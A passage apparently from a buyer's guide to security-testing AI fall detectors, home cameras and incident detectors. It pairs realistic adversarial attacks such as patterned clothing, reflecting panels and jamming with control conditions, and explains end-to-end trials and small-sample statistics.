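| EU medical-device law | Since 26 May 2021 | Not named |
| US medical-device law | Security duties since 29 March 2023 | Draft FDA guidance only |

A product can therefore satisfy every rule now in force for home devices even if no one has tested whether its model can be fooled. A buyer who wants that test will usually have to require it in the contract.

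### A test plan for a buyer

The buyer should start with what a likely attacker can reach. If a device signs its video and keeps its model in the cloud, there is little reason to pay for a white-box test on its video stream, but the buyer should still check what happens when a second person enters the room. The table pairs some realistic attacks with comparisons that show whether the attack itself caused any change in the results.

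| System | Attack to try | Comparison | Ordinary failures to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fall detector | Patterned clothing; a sign or picture on the wall; a flickering lamp | Plain clothing; a neutral picture; random flicker | Slow collapses, poor light, furniture in the way |
| Wi-Fi or radar fall detector | A second person who stays; a reflecting panel at several distances | An empty room; a panel that isn't switching | Pets, fans, moved furniture, ordinary smart-home radios |
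| Home security camera | Jamming, simulated by disconnecting the network; patterned clothing | Normal connection; plain clothing | Router restarts, rain, darkness |
| Crossing or incident detector | Suppressed or invented detections, on a closed site | The same crossing or stopped car with no attack | Distance, glare, crowds, slow walkers |

Each trial should run from the event to the response. For a fall alarm, success could mean that a responder receives the alert within two minutes, regardless of how many clips the model classifies correctly. The buyer should record missed events, delays and false alarms separately, because fixing one can make another worse. Measuring false alarms requires several weeks of ordinary use as well as staged trials.

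Small tests can make a detector look more reliable than it is. If a detector catches all 30 staged falls, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. If it catches 36 of 40 falls normally and 24 of 40 with a patterned gown, the measured drop is 30 percentage points. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 48 points, which is enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely.

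If the product includes a defence against attacks, the testers should know how it works and have time to adapt their attacks to it. They should also try simple methods, such as closing an alert remotely or covering the lens, since those may defeat the system first. The buyer should agree on pass marks before testing starts and repeat a smaller version of the tests after every update that changes the model, its instructions or the alert threshold.
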